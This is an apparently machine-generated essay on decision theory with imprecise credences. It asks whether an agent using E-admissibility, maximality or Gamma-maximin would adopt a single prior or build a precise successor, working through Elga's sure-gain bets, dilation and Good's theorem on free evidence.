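# Whether an agent with imprecise credences would turn itself into a precise one

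## What is an agent with imprecise credences, and what would becoming precise involve?

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, normally gives an agent a single probability function, which assigns each proposition a number between 0 and 1. That number is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in the proposition. The agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values the option could yield, each multiplied by its probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, gives the example of a bet that wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 if it does not. For an agent who values every dollar equally and has a credence of 20% in rain, the bet is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = $6.80. Refusing it is worth $0, so the agent accepts.

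An agent of this kind is precise. Some philosophers, statisticians and economists think that thin evidence often doesn't support a single probability, so they model the agent with a set of probability functions, called its credal set (or "representor"). Its credences are then imprecise. How such an agent ought to choose has long been disputed. A less familiar question is whether it would keep the set or make itself precise if it could rewrite its beliefs or build the agent that will act in its place. The answer depends on the rule by which it chooses and on what becoming precise involves.

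### Why a set and not a number

Elga argues against imprecise credences, but he first presents their appeal fairly. If you have tossed a biased coin thousands of times and seen 83% heads, your confidence in heads on the next toss should be close to 83%. Your confidence that the number of people born in 1984 was even should clearly be about 50%, though you know almost nothing about it. Now suppose a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. You have no statistics on whether the next object will be toothpaste, and the situation isn't symmetrical enough to suggest a figure. The natural answer is a range, and Elga suggests 10% to 80%.

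Suppose the agent's credence in a proposition H is the interval [0.1, 0.8], and a ticket pays 1 if H is true and nothing otherwise. The ticket's expected utility under each probability function in the agent's credal set equals the probability that function gives H, so it takes every value from 0.1 to 0.8 across the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which every member has complete and exact opinions, and only the committee as a whole is undecided. When the agent learns something, it updates each function in the set by conditioning on the new information.

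One argument for using sets of credences is that they distinguish how much evidence there is from which way it points. Suppose you have watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and you have another coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. A precise agent will probably have a credence of 0.5 in heads for both. An agent with sets of credences would have {0.5} for the first coin and could have the whole interval [0, 1] for the second. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this difference is worth representing. Precise Bayesians answer that they can already represent it, because one more head barely moves the credence about the tested coin but moves the credence about the untested one a good deal. That is true, but it does not explain why anyone would prefer to bet on the tested coin, since an agent with a credence of 0.5 for each coin values the two bets equally.

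In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", though there is some dispute about how common this pattern is. No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. An agent whose probability for red is exactly 1/3, and whose probability for blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, can have both. The example also shows why the model needs a set of probability functions and not just an interval for each proposition. If a function in the set gives blue probability b, it gives yellow 2/3 − b, so every function gives "blue or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3. Separate intervals for blue and yellow would not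 capture this.

Whether imprecision comes from a shortage of thought or a shortage of evidence matters for an agent that can improve itself. Elga says the view he opposes concerns evidence, since an exact credence about the bag would still seem unjustified even if the agent had every possible computer and brain upgrade. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, holds that even an ideal agent with unlimited time to reflect may lack a precise probability when information is missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield holds instead that evidence always supports a precise credence, and that only limited computing capacity excuses real agents from having one. If Schoenfield is right, an agent that made itself a better reasoner would lose its imprecision without having to decide to, whereas on Weirich's view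 it could still have a set of credences however well it reasoned.

### Three rules for choosing

At a price of 0.05 every member of the committee would buy the ticket on H, and at 0.9 none would. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, requires at a minimum that any rule extending expected utility exclude an option if some one alternative has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set. At a price of 0.5 the members disagree, and the rules give different answers.

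E-admissibility, the rule of the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option if at least one probability in the credal set ranks it best. Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley discussed and seems to have favored, permits an option unless a single alternative is better according to every probability in the set. They sound alike, and Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, locates the difference in the order of two quantifiers. Write E_p(a) for the expected utility of option a under the probability p:

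- a is E-admissible if there is a p in the set such that, for every alternative b, E_p(a) ≥ E_p(b).
- a is maximal if, for every alternative b, there is a p in the set such that E_p(a) ≥ E_p(b).

An option is E-admissible if a single p in the agent's set gives it at least as much expected utility as every alternative. It is maximal if, for each alternative, some p in the set gives it at least as much expected utility as that alternative, and this p can differ between alternatives. So every E-admissible option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be E-admissible.

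Gamma-maximin, which economists call maxmin expected utility, chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, describes this as the best you can do in a game against nature, where nature picks the probability that is worst for you. The rule produces the Ellsberg pattern. An agent who follows it prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, because their lowest expected values are 1/3 and 0, and prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", because their lowest expected values are 2/3 and 1/3.

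If the credal set has only one member, all three rules come down to maximizing expected utility. With more than one they can disagree sharply, and the ticket shows how. Suppose the agent has to do one of three things: buy the ticket on H for 0.5, buy a matching ticket on not-H for 0.5, or pay a fee of 0.05 and hold neither. (Walking away for free is not on offer. If it were, nobody would pay the fee.)

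| Option | Expected utility when H has probability p | Lowest over [0.1, 0.8] | Highest | E-admissible? | Maximal? | Gamma-maximin choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on H at 0.5 | p − 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | yes | yes | no |
| Ticket on not-H at 0.5 | 0.5 − p | −0.3 | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| Fee | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | no | yes | yes |

The ticket on H is best if p is above 0.5, and the ticket on not-H is best if p is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 both are worth 0, which still beats losing 0.05. The fee is never the best option, so it is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because neither ticket beats it at every probability in the set. The ticket on H beats the fee only when p is above 0.45, the ticket on not-H beats it only when p is below 0.55, and the set includes values well below 0.45 and well above 0.55. Under gamma-maximin, only the column of lowest values matters, so the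 agent chooses the fee.

This comparison has the same structure as one by Schervish and colleagues, who use a sure payment of 0.4 against two opposite bets. It also shows what an agent gives up by becoming precise. No precise agent would pay the fee, whatever its credence in H. In this one decision, an imprecise agent that chooses by E-admissibility will do something that some precise agent would do, while one that uses Gamma-maximin will do something that no precise agent would.

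Bradley argues for maximality, though only as a minimum requirement, and one of the complaints against E-admissibility applies to the ticket case. If the agent can choose only between the fee and the ticket on H, the fee is E-admissible, since it is best for every p below 0.45. If the agent can choose only between the fee and the ticket on not-H, the fee is again E-admissible, since it is best for every p above 0.55. But when all three options are available, the fee is no longer E-admissible. It is odd that an option should be acceptable against each rival separately but not against both together. A defender of E-admissibility can reply that the oddity is harmless, because the two defenses of the fee rest on incompatible opinions about H, and nobody who held one of those opinions could use the other defense. I think this reply is the better argument, but it assumes that a choice must be supported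 by some single opinion, which Bradley would deny.

Now suppose the agent can toss a fair coin to decide which ticket to buy. Before the coin lands, the expected utility of the toss is ½(p − 0.5) + ½(0.5 − p), which is 0 whatever p is. Since 0 is more than −0.05, the toss is better than the fee under every probability in the set, and maximality now rules the fee out. Gamma-maximin now selects the toss instead of the fee, because the toss's lowest expected utility is 0. E-admissibility already excluded the fee, so none of these rules now allows it. Both tickets remain E-admissible and maximal, and so is the toss, because it ties for best when p is exactly 0.5.

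Troffaes describes a case with six options on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. One option pays a sure 2.35, and it is maximal and the Gamma-maximin choice but not E-admissible. Choosing between two of the other options at random, with chances of 20% and 80%, has an expected value of 2.4 whatever the probability of heads. Troffaes takes this as a reason to doubt that the sure 2.35 was ever a good choice. Bradley rejects that inference, since an agent that cannot randomize has no reason to care that an option would look bad if more options were available. This seems fair for such an agent, but one that can generate a random number already has the extra options. Schervish and colleagues show that E-admissibility and maximality always agree once an agent can take any mixture of its options, provided the credal set includes its own boundary and every weighted average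 of its members, as the set behind [0.1, 0.8] does.

### What "becoming precise" could mean

The most literal way for the agent to become precise is to change its beliefs, discarding every probability in its set but one and holding, say, a credence of exactly 0.45 in H. Learning can narrow the set, and if the agent finds out that H is true, every probability in it becomes 1. Without such evidence, the agent would be discarding probabilities that nothing it knows has ruled out. Levi, in a passage that Elga quotes, thinks an exact judgment can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" when the evidence is this limited. It is not obvious that calculating payoffs could answer that charge. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni 2024) argues that good performance offers very little guidance about what to believe. According to the paper, the standard of good performance either permits a very wide range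 of beliefs and decisions or, unless one adds substantive assumptions, sets an objective unrelated to what one ultimately cares about.

An agent could also keep its imprecise credences and change only how it acts. It would adopt a plan that specifies what to do at every choice it may face, after every observation, and that is optimal under a single probability function. Elga considers a rule of roughly this kind, on which the agent bets as though its credence were the midpoint of its interval, here 0.45. Faced with the two tickets and the fee, it would buy the ticket on not-H, which is worth 0.05 at that credence, while the ticket on H and the fee are each worth −0.05. Judged by its bets alone, it would look like a precise agent. Elga objects that if it is fishy for evidence to require a credence of exactly 45%, it is just as fishy for evidence to require a price of exactly $45 for a ticket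 worth $100 if H is true. This is an objection to requiring everyone with the same set of probabilities to use the midpoint. It is much weaker against an agent that chooses one of several plans it finds acceptable and does not claim that the evidence determined the choice.

Or the agent could build a successor with a single prior, meaning one starting probability function that the successor will update and use for all its later choices. The builder need not share that prior. It evaluates the successor as it would any other option, using its own credal set and decision rule to assess what the successor is likely to do.

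Adopting a plan and building a successor can lead to different choices, as the ticket example shows. Suppose a Gamma-maximin agent can fix in advance what will happen when the two tickets, the fee and the coin come up. Its best plan is to toss the coin and buy accordingly, and that plan is also optimal at a probability of 0.5 in H. A successor with a prior of 0.5 will follow some plan that is optimal at 0.5, but not necessarily this one. It values the toss and both tickets at exactly 0, so it may buy the ticket on H every time. For the builder, that conduct has a lowest value of −0.4, which is far worse than paying the fee. The builder therefore has good reason to adopt a plan that a precise agent would approve, and good reason not to hand the decision to that agent unless it can also settle how the successor breaks ties. The builder's own credence in H stays at [0.1, 0.8] throughout.

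The agent gets the benefit of the toss only if it sticks to its plan. Suppose the coin has landed and the agent is about to buy the ticket on H, but can still pay the fee instead. If it applies Gamma-maximin afresh, it will compare −0.4 with −0.05 and pay the fee. Nothing in the rule requires it to follow its earlier decision. A successor with a single prior does not have this problem, because the coin's landing does not change how much it values either ticket. It also applies its exact credences to choices the builder did not foresee, which can be an advantage or a danger depending on the choices.

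### Reflective stability

An agent is reflectively stable if, by its own standards, it would see no reason to change its beliefs or decision rule even if it could. The LessWrong entry *Reflective stability* gives a stricter definition, under which an agent is stable in some respect if it will only build successors, or modify itself into agents, that think similarly in that respect. For example, an agent that wants only paperclips is stable in its goal because it will only build other agents that want paperclips.

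The entry's contrasting case is a satisficer, an agent content with any option whose expected utility is high enough. It will approve of building another satisficer, so the entry calls it reflectively consistent. But it may also approve of building an agent that maximizes expected utility, if it expects the results to be good enough, so it is not stable in the strict sense. Agents that choose by E-admissibility or maximality can be unstable in the same way, because their rules often permit several options at once. Such an agent may be permitted either to keep its credal set or to give it up, and what it does then depends on how it picks among permitted options. Gamma-maximin usually selects one option, or a few that tie, so it is more likely to give a definite answer, but as the fee and the coin showed, that answer can change when one option is added.

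The words "in some regard" also matter, because an agent might become precise in one way but not another. It might keep its imprecise credences, since no evidence favors one probability function in its set over another, and still commit to a plan that a single probability function would endorse. It might be willing to build a precise successor for one known decision but not for a long, unpredictable future. We can't answer whether an imprecise agent would become precise until we specify which change we mean, what options the agent has, and whether we are asking what its decision rule permits or what it requires.

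Some familiar complaints about imprecise credences give an agent no reason, by its own lights, to become precise. The classic argument for precise credences is the Dutch book, a collection of bets that an agent accepts one at a time and that together guarantee it a loss. Schervish and colleagues prove that if any of the three rules requires an agent to prefer each bet in a finite collection to not betting, the bets together cannot guarantee a loss. If an imprecise agent has a reason to want to be different, the most likely source is the sure gains it may pass up, as in a pair of bets that Elga devised.

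## Why might such an agent want to change itself?

### Refusing a sure gain

Elga's two bets concern some proposition H, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A bookmaker offers the agent bet A, then offers bet B as soon as the agent has decided about A. The agent knows all of this beforehand, cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and learns nothing about H between the two offers. Its credence in H is [0.1, 0.8] throughout. If it takes both bets, it gains $5 whether or not H is true.

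Both bets can be treated as trades in a ticket that pays $25 if H is true. Accepting A is equivalent to selling the ticket for $15, and accepting B is equivalent to buying it for $10. At a credence of p the ticket is worth 25p dollars, so a precise agent sells if p is below 0.6 and buys if p is above 0.4. Every p meets at least one of these conditions, so no precise agent turns down both bets. For the imprecise agent, the ticket is worth anything from $2.50 to $20, and both prices fall within that range.

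| Bets accepted | Result if H | Result if not H | Expected value when H has probability p | Lowest over [0.1, 0.8] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A only | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | −5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | −7.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent judges each bet on its own. E-admissibility permits it to refuse A, which loses money on average if p is above 0.6, and to refuse B, which loses money on average if p is below 0.4. Maximality gives the same answers, since the two rules coincide when there are only two options. The agent may therefore refuse A using a probability of 0.8 and then refuse B using a probability of 0.1. Gamma-maximin requires both refusals, because the lowest expected values of A and B, −5 and −7.5, are negative. Under any of these rules, the agent can end up with nothing when taking both bets would have guaranteed it $5.

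Elga thinks a perfectly rational agent in this position will accept at least one of the bets. It need not accept both, since someone confident of H has good reason to take B alone. But refusing both is worse than accepting both however H turns out, and the agent can see this from the start. Elga therefore rejects any rule that permits refusing both, including Levi's and Walley's. He adds that a suitable pair of bets exists for every agent with an imprecise credence in anything. The agent can also lose out on more than $5. If the bookmaker offered to buy the $25 ticket at $19 and sell it at $3, an agent applying Gamma-maximin to each offer separately would refuse both and give up $16.

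Elga admits that he has no further argument for his premise. He asks the reader to picture an agent refusing both bets and to agree that something has gone wrong. Levi, whose rule has this consequence, accepted it. He held that a rational agent need not optimize against the same probability in two separate decisions, and that demanding this would make our judgments too rigid over time. The statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld mentioned a remark attributed to General George Marshall, that a coward is someone who will take neither a bet on an event nor a bet against it at odds of 1:2, and replied that cowards may be rational.

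A more substantial reply is that the agent never chooses between taking both bets and taking neither, because it makes two choices in sequence. If it could choose once from the four rows of the table, all three rules would exclude "neither", because "A and B" is better at every probability. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, accuse Elga of conflating the single choice with the sequence, which is harmless for precise agents but not for imprecise ones. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, likewise denies that Elga's premise follows from the familiar principle that you should never choose an option when another on offer is certain to be better.

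Chandler then proposes a weaker premise. Elga assumes that the agent knows which bets are coming and that its credence in H won't change. Chandler adds that the agent is certain of its own credal set, and certain that this set will stay the same, that it will choose rationally when B arrives, and that it will remember what it did about A. Such an agent can reason backward from the second choice, and if it uses Gamma-maximin, it will never refuse both bets. If it has accepted A, it will accept B, because holding both bets guarantees $5, while holding A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. If it has refused A, it will refuse B, because B alone has a lowest expected value of −$7.50. Accepting A therefore leads to $5 and refusing A leads to nothing, so the agent will accept A and then B.

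Gamma-maximin thus requires an agent to refuse both bets only if the agent ignores the rest of the sequence. Elga (2012) concedes this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* and credits Seidenfeld with raising it to him earlier. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule against Elga in the same way.

Under the permissive rules, an agent that looks ahead may still refuse both bets. Whatever it does about A, E-admissibility permits it to accept or refuse B afterward, so it may reasonably think itself equally likely to do either. If so, at a probability of 0.8 for H, refusing A is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = $5, and accepting A is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × (−5) = $0. Refusing A is therefore E-admissible. Once B is offered, refusing it is also E-admissible, because refusing is better at a probability of 0.1. Chandler proves that E-admissibility and maximality both violate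 even his weaker premise. He doesn't argue that rationality requires this premise, only that Elga gives no reason to prefer the stronger one. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also find Elga's assumptions too strong.

### Paying to stay ignorant

Looking ahead wins the Gamma-maximin agent its $5, but loses it money in other cases. Let X be the proposition that a fair coin lands heads. X is independent of H, so whether H is true makes no difference to the chance of heads. A ticket that pays 1 if X is true costs 0.4. Buying it has an expected profit of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 under every probability in the agent's set, so the agent should buy it under all three rules.

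Now suppose that before deciding, the agent can find out, without giving anything up, whether X and H agree, meaning that both are true or both are false. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) discusses a story by the philosopher Roger White that shows how this could happen. A friend who knows whether H is true paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. If H is true, he writes "H" on the heads side and "not H" on the tails side. If H is false, he swaps the labels. You then watch the coin land. If "H" faces up, X and H agree, and if "not H" faces up, they disagree.

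Any member of the credal set that gives H a probability of p gives agreement between X and H a probability of ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. Its probability for X is therefore ½p ÷ ½ = p after learning that they agree, and 1 − p after learning that they disagree. The agent's credence in X was exactly 0.5 before the toss, but it becomes [0.1, 0.8] if the agent learns that they agree and [0.2, 0.9] if it learns that they disagree. The range of credences widens whatever the agent learns, which is called dilation.

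After agreement the ticket's lowest expected value is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and after disagreement it is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so a Gamma-maximin agent declines the ticket in both cases. An agent that looks ahead can foresee that it will end up with 0 if it watches the coin, and that if it looks away it will buy the ticket, which then has an expected value of 0.1. It will therefore pay any fee below 0.1 not to watch.

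*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives a starker case. Ten black and 10 white marbles are split in an unknown way between two urns of 10, and a coin picks the urn. A bet on drawing black wins 3 or loses 1. The bet's expected value is 1 beforehand, but it ranges from −1 to 3 once the agent learns which urn the coin picked. A Gamma-maximin agent would then refuse the bet, so she would pay any fee below 1 not to be told.

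A precise agent would never do this. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by conditioning never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Evidence is free in Good's sense if looking at it changes neither the options nor the value of their outcomes. (Hearing who the murderer is isn't free if you are about to read the novel.) Write E[a | e] for the expected utility of option a after answer e. An agent that chooses without looking can expect

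max over a of Σ P(e) · E[a | e],

where the sum runs over the possible answers. An agent that looks first can choose separately after each answer, so it can expect

Σ P(e) · max over a of E[a | e].

The expected value of choosing after learning the answer can't be lower than that of choosing beforehand, because after each answer the best option is at least as good as the one the agent would have fixed in advance. It is higher if some answer would make the agent strictly prefer a different option.

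Good's theorem holds separately for each probability in the imprecise agent's set. The table shows the results for three of them in the painted coin case.

| Probability of H | Value of not watching | Value of watching, if this probability alone guides the purchase | Value of watching, if the agent then declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

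Bradley and Steele also picture the credal set as a committee, and they use this picture to explain the discrepancy. Each member would want to watch if it could make the purchase decision afterward. But the whole committee makes that decision, by Gamma-maximin, and every member foresees that the committee will decline, so they agree that it is better not to watch. Good's proof assumes that whoever assesses the value of the evidence also decides how to act on it, but no member of the Gamma-maximin agent's committee makes that decision alone.

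Some critics conclude that dilation discredits imprecise credences altogether. Pedersen and Wheeler think that many of the most striking examples rely on a confusion about independence. An answer can't dilate a credence if the two are independent under every probability in the set. Here H is independent of X, but not of whether X and H agree, unless p is 0.5. Agreement is evidence for heads if p is above 0.5 and against heads if p is below 0.5. So learning whether X and H agree does bear on H, but the agent is unsure in which direction. That makes the wider credence less mysterious, but the Gamma-maximin agent will still pay the fee.

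The agent could also keep its imprecise credences and change how it learns. Pedersen and Wheeler describe the approach of the philosopher Henry Kyburg, which avoids dilation by always using the most precise estimate available. Such an agent would keep 0.5 for X after either answer and buy the ticket, but it would no longer always update by conditioning.

### Losses a rule requires and losses it only permits

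E-admissibility and maximality don't force the agent to pay. After either answer, some probabilities in the set favor buying the ticket and others favor declining, so both rules permit either choice. When the agent decides whether to watch, it doesn't yet know what it will do afterward. Bradley and Steele therefore have each probability assign watching a set of values, one for each combination of later choices that the rule permits. They exclude an option only if, under every probability, its highest value is lower than a rival's lowest value. At a probability of 0.8 for H, watching is worth between −0.1 and 0.2, depending on what the agent does next, and not watching is worth 0.1. Because 0.1 falls within that range, neither option excludes the other.

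From this they prove that maximality never forbids looking at free evidence. After each answer, the option that a given probability ranks best is among those the rule permits. The set of values that this probability assigns to looking therefore includes the value looking would have if that probability alone guided the later choice. By Good's theorem, that value is at least as high as the value of not looking, so the agent is never required to pay to avoid looking. The same is true of E-admissibility. Molinari compares the options in a different way and also finds that paying to avoid the painted coin is permitted but not required.

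With the numbers used here, Bradley and Steele's version of maximality permits an agent to pay up to 0.25 not to watch the coin, which is more than the ticket is worth. This is because, at a probability of 0.1 for H, watching has an expected value of only −0.15 if the agent goes on to buy after agreement and decline after disagreement. A Gamma-maximin agent would never pay more than 0.1.

Bradley and Steele argue that an imprecise agent can't do better than this. Its decision rule has to violate one of two axioms of expected utility theory. Ordering requires the agent to be able to rank any two options. Independence requires that an agent who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third gamble. Earlier work by Seidenfeld and others had shown that an agent that looks ahead but violates independence will pay to avoid information.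 Gamma-maximin satisfies ordering but violates independence, as in the coin example. After agreement the agent prefers declining to buying, because 0 is more than −0.3. When each option is mixed evenly with buying after disagreement, the lowest value is −0.1 if the agent declines after agreement and 0.1 if it buys, so its preference reverses. Maximality violates ordering instead, and it permits the agent to make choices that lead to losses but doesn't require it to.

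Elga and his critics disagree mainly about whether that difference excuses the permissive rules. Elga condemns any rule that permits an agent to refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele use a weaker standard, that a rule must never make avoiding free evidence the only permitted choice. Their standard is more plausible for judging whether the agent is irrational. But it is less reassuring to an agent deciding whether to redesign itself, because that agent will care about what it is likely to do as well as what its rule allows. Molinari offers a different reassurance by proving that imprecise agents always defer to their better-informed selves in a certain sense, much as you might defer to an expert. But the Gamma-maximin agent at the painted coin could defer completely to its later credences and still pay the fee, because it worries about the choice it will make with them.

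### What the agent has reason to change

Elga's bets give a Gamma-maximin agent that looks ahead no reason to change, because it already collects the $5. An agent that uses E-admissibility or maximality has some reason to change if it can commit to its choices in advance. Chandler points out that rationality can't require an agent to be able to bind itself to a sequence of choices. But an agent that can rewrite itself may well have that ability. It could then compare taking both bets directly with taking neither, and E-admissibility and maximality both exclude taking neither.

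That is a reason to avoid only one of the four sequences, and avoiding it takes much less than a single prior. The agent could accept B whenever it has refused A and leave everything else open. Elga objects to doing this by a plan, because an agent that cares only about money has no reason to keep to the plan once B arrives. He also objects to doing it by narrowing the agent's credence, because refusing a bet is no evidence about H. Betting at the midpoint of each interval isn't a reliable remedy either. In his errata, Elga withdraws his claim that an agent who does this bets like a precise one, and credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with a counterexample. The claim could fail if, for example, an agent knows nothing about which of three horses will win and has a credence of [0, 1] in each, and also in "the first or the second". It would then value a ticket on the first horse, a ticket on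 the second, and a ticket that pays if either wins at 0.5 each, which no single probability function allows.

A precise successor would not refuse both bets, but it might do something its builder likes less. It would take both bets and collect the $5 only if its prior for H were between 0.4 and 0.6. With a prior of 0.7 it would take B alone, which could have an expected value as low as −$7.50 by the builder's credences.

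The painted coin gives the Gamma-maximin agent a stronger reason to act, since it is prepared to pay to prevent its own later choice. It wants to buy the ticket whatever the coin shows, which is worth 0.1 under every probability in its set. A successor with a prior between 0.4 and 0.6 for H would do this. A successor with a prior of 0.8 would buy after agreement and decline after disagreement. The original agent would put the lowest value of that conduct at −0.15, which is worse than watching the coin and buying nothing. So the agent has reason to guarantee the purchase, but only some priors would do so. An agent that follows E-admissibility or maximality may watch the coin for free, and it has reason to change only if it expects that it would otherwise pay, which its rule also permits.

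How much either problem matters depends on the decisions the agent expects to face. Bookmakers rarely offer a sure profit, but the same pattern can arise when two ventures insure each other, such as an umbrella stall and an ice cream stall that each look too risky alone. An agent that will make many such choices, without knowing in advance which ones, can't protect itself with a short list of special instructions, so a single prior starts to look convenient.

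## Do E-admissibility and maximality permit adopting a single prior?

Suppose an agent with imprecise credences uses its own decision rule to decide whether to adopt a single prior. For each probability function p in its credal set, it has an option, "become p", in which it turns into a precise agent with prior p or builds one to act in its place. Its only other option is to stay as it is. E-admissibility and maximality both permit every "become p" option. Whether they also permit staying depends on how the agent would choose if it stayed.

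Someone might object that these rules apply to choices among bets or medical treatments, but not to choices about how to make later choices. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) answers a similar objection. A person who leaves instructions for a stockbroker, or appoints a proxy, without knowing what options will be available is already choosing how later choices will be made. Decision rules are also supposed to depend only on the agent's credences and utilities, whatever the options are about, so anyone who wants an exception for self-modification has to justify it.

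### Why each probability ranks itself best

The argument that the rules permit adoption goes as follows.

1. Whatever the agent becomes, it will do something at every choice it meets, after everything it learns. Each option therefore amounts to carrying out some plan. If chance affects what the agent does, the option amounts to a lottery over plans.
2. A precise agent with prior p carries out a plan whose expected utility under p is as high as any plan's. If it learns one answer and then chooses once, this follows as in Good's theorem: it takes the option that p ranks best after each answer, so no other plan can be worth more under p. If there are several choices in a row, the same reasoning applies to the last one, then to the one before it, and so on back to the start.
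3. A lottery over plans is worth the weighted average of what the plans are worth, so it can't be worth more than the best of them.
4. Under p, then, "become p" is worth at least as much as staying and at least as much as "become q" for every q. Since p is in the agent's set, "become p" is E-admissible, and therefore maximal too.

The second step is the result that expected utility theory recommends itself. Pettigrew (2023) gives a short proof in *On choosing how to choose*.

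In terms of the committee, each member would put itself in charge, and the rules let any one member do so without the others' agreement. The argument does not favor moderate priors over extreme ones. An agent with a credence of [0.1, 0.8] in H may become an agent with a credence of 0.8, although most members would prefer another option.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that adopting a prior p does not itself lower utility. If it lowers utility by c, then adopting p has higher expected utility under p than staying imprecise only if the resulting change in conduct raises expected utility under p by at least c.

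The options and payoffs an agent faces must also not depend on what kind of agent it is. Suppose a bookmaker offers Elga's two bets only to agents it knows to be imprecise, hoping they will refuse both. An imprecise agent that would in fact take both bets earns $5 by staying imprecise, while every precise successor earns nothing. Staying imprecise is then better under every probability in the set, so neither rule permits adopting a single prior. Pettigrew and colleagues point to a better-known case of the same kind, Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a box only if it foresaw that you would leave a second, smaller prize alone. Causal decision theorists hold that you should take both prizes once the prediction has been made, but they can accept that it is worth paying, before the prediction, for a pill that will make you leave the smaller one.

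The third step also treats the unmodified agent's picks as chance events unrelated to H. If the agent's hunches tended to be right about H for reasons that none of its credences captured, following them might work better than any fixed plan. Pettigrew rules this out by assuming that how an agent breaks ties is independent of the state of the world.

Finally, p must assign probabilities not only to H but also to what the agent will learn and which choices it will face. An imprecise agent will usually be unsure about these things too, so each member of its set combines opinions about H with opinions about the choices to come. The argument applies to each member separately. Pettigrew and colleagues show that it also holds if the choices on offer are themselves evidence. If a bookmaker offers bet A mostly when H is true, the successor only has to take account of that when the offer comes. But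 the argument gives no assurance about choices that p treats as impossible. If p assigns zero probability to being offered bets on horses, it will rank "become p" best however foolish the successor's opinions about horses are.

### Whether the agent may also stay as it is

In Elga's bets, the value of staying imprecise depends heavily on how the agent picks among permissible options. Suppose the agent can modify itself before the two offers arrive. The table compares the precise agents it could become with two ways of staying imprecise. Amounts are expected values in dollars, given the probability of H shown.

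| What the agent does | Conduct | At 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 | Ranked best by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes precise, prior below 0.4 | A only | 12.5 | 2.5 | −5 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Becomes precise, prior from 0.4 to 0.6 | A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Becomes precise, prior above 0.6 | B only | −7.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Stays, tosses a coin at each bet | any of the four combinations | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | none |
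| Stays, always takes A and refuses B | A only | 12.5 | 2.5 | −5 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

An agent that judges each bet separately may accept or refuse it under either rule. If it decides by tossing a fair coin, its expected value is ½(15 − 25p) + ½(25p − 10), which is 2.5 whatever p is. Becoming an agent with a prior of 0.5 is worth 5 whatever p is. Adopting that prior is therefore better under every probability in the set, and both rules forbid the agent to stay imprecise if it will decide by coin toss. If it instead accepts each bet with probability x, it expects 5x, which is less than 5 unless it always accepts.

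The settled agent in the last row, by contrast, may stay as it is. It acts exactly as a successor with a prior of 0.3 would, so every probability in the set values the agent and that successor equally, and those up to 0.4 rank both best. The coin-tosser's problem is that it doesn't coordinate its two bets. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that E-admissibility rules out a picking strategy, a way of selecting one option in each decision problem, unless it is almost certain to match what some single probability in the set would choose.

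E-admissibility still permits some randomizing. If an agent always accepts A and tosses a coin to decide whether to accept B, its expected payoff is 10 − 12.5p. At p = 0.4 this is 5, the same as for taking A alone or taking both, so the policy is E-admissible, though 0.4 is the only probability at which it is optimal.

Many agents will neither toss a coin nor have a settled plan, and won't know what they are going to do. If such an agent gives each response a precise credence of one half, it is in the same position as the coin-tosser. But an agent that is imprecise about H may well be imprecise about itself. Suppose its credence that it will accept A runs from 0.05 to 0.95, its credence that it will accept B does too, and its set includes every combination of these with a probability for H. For every member of the set, some precise successor is strictly better than staying imprecise, so E-admissibility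 forbids staying. This agrees with what Pettigrew and colleagues suggest for imprecise forecasts of one's own choices. Maximality permits staying, because no single successor is better according to every member. If a member gives H a probability of 0.1, accepting A 0.95 and accepting B 0.05, then by its probabilities staying is worth $11.50 and adopting a prior of 0.5 is worth only $5. By the probabilities of a member with the opposite opinions, staying is worth far more than adopting a prior of 0.3.

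So an agent that uses maximality can justify staying as it is by being vague enough about its own future behavior. This is a weak defense, because under every prior in its credal set some precise successor would do better, and the priors differ only on which one.

### The change goes one way

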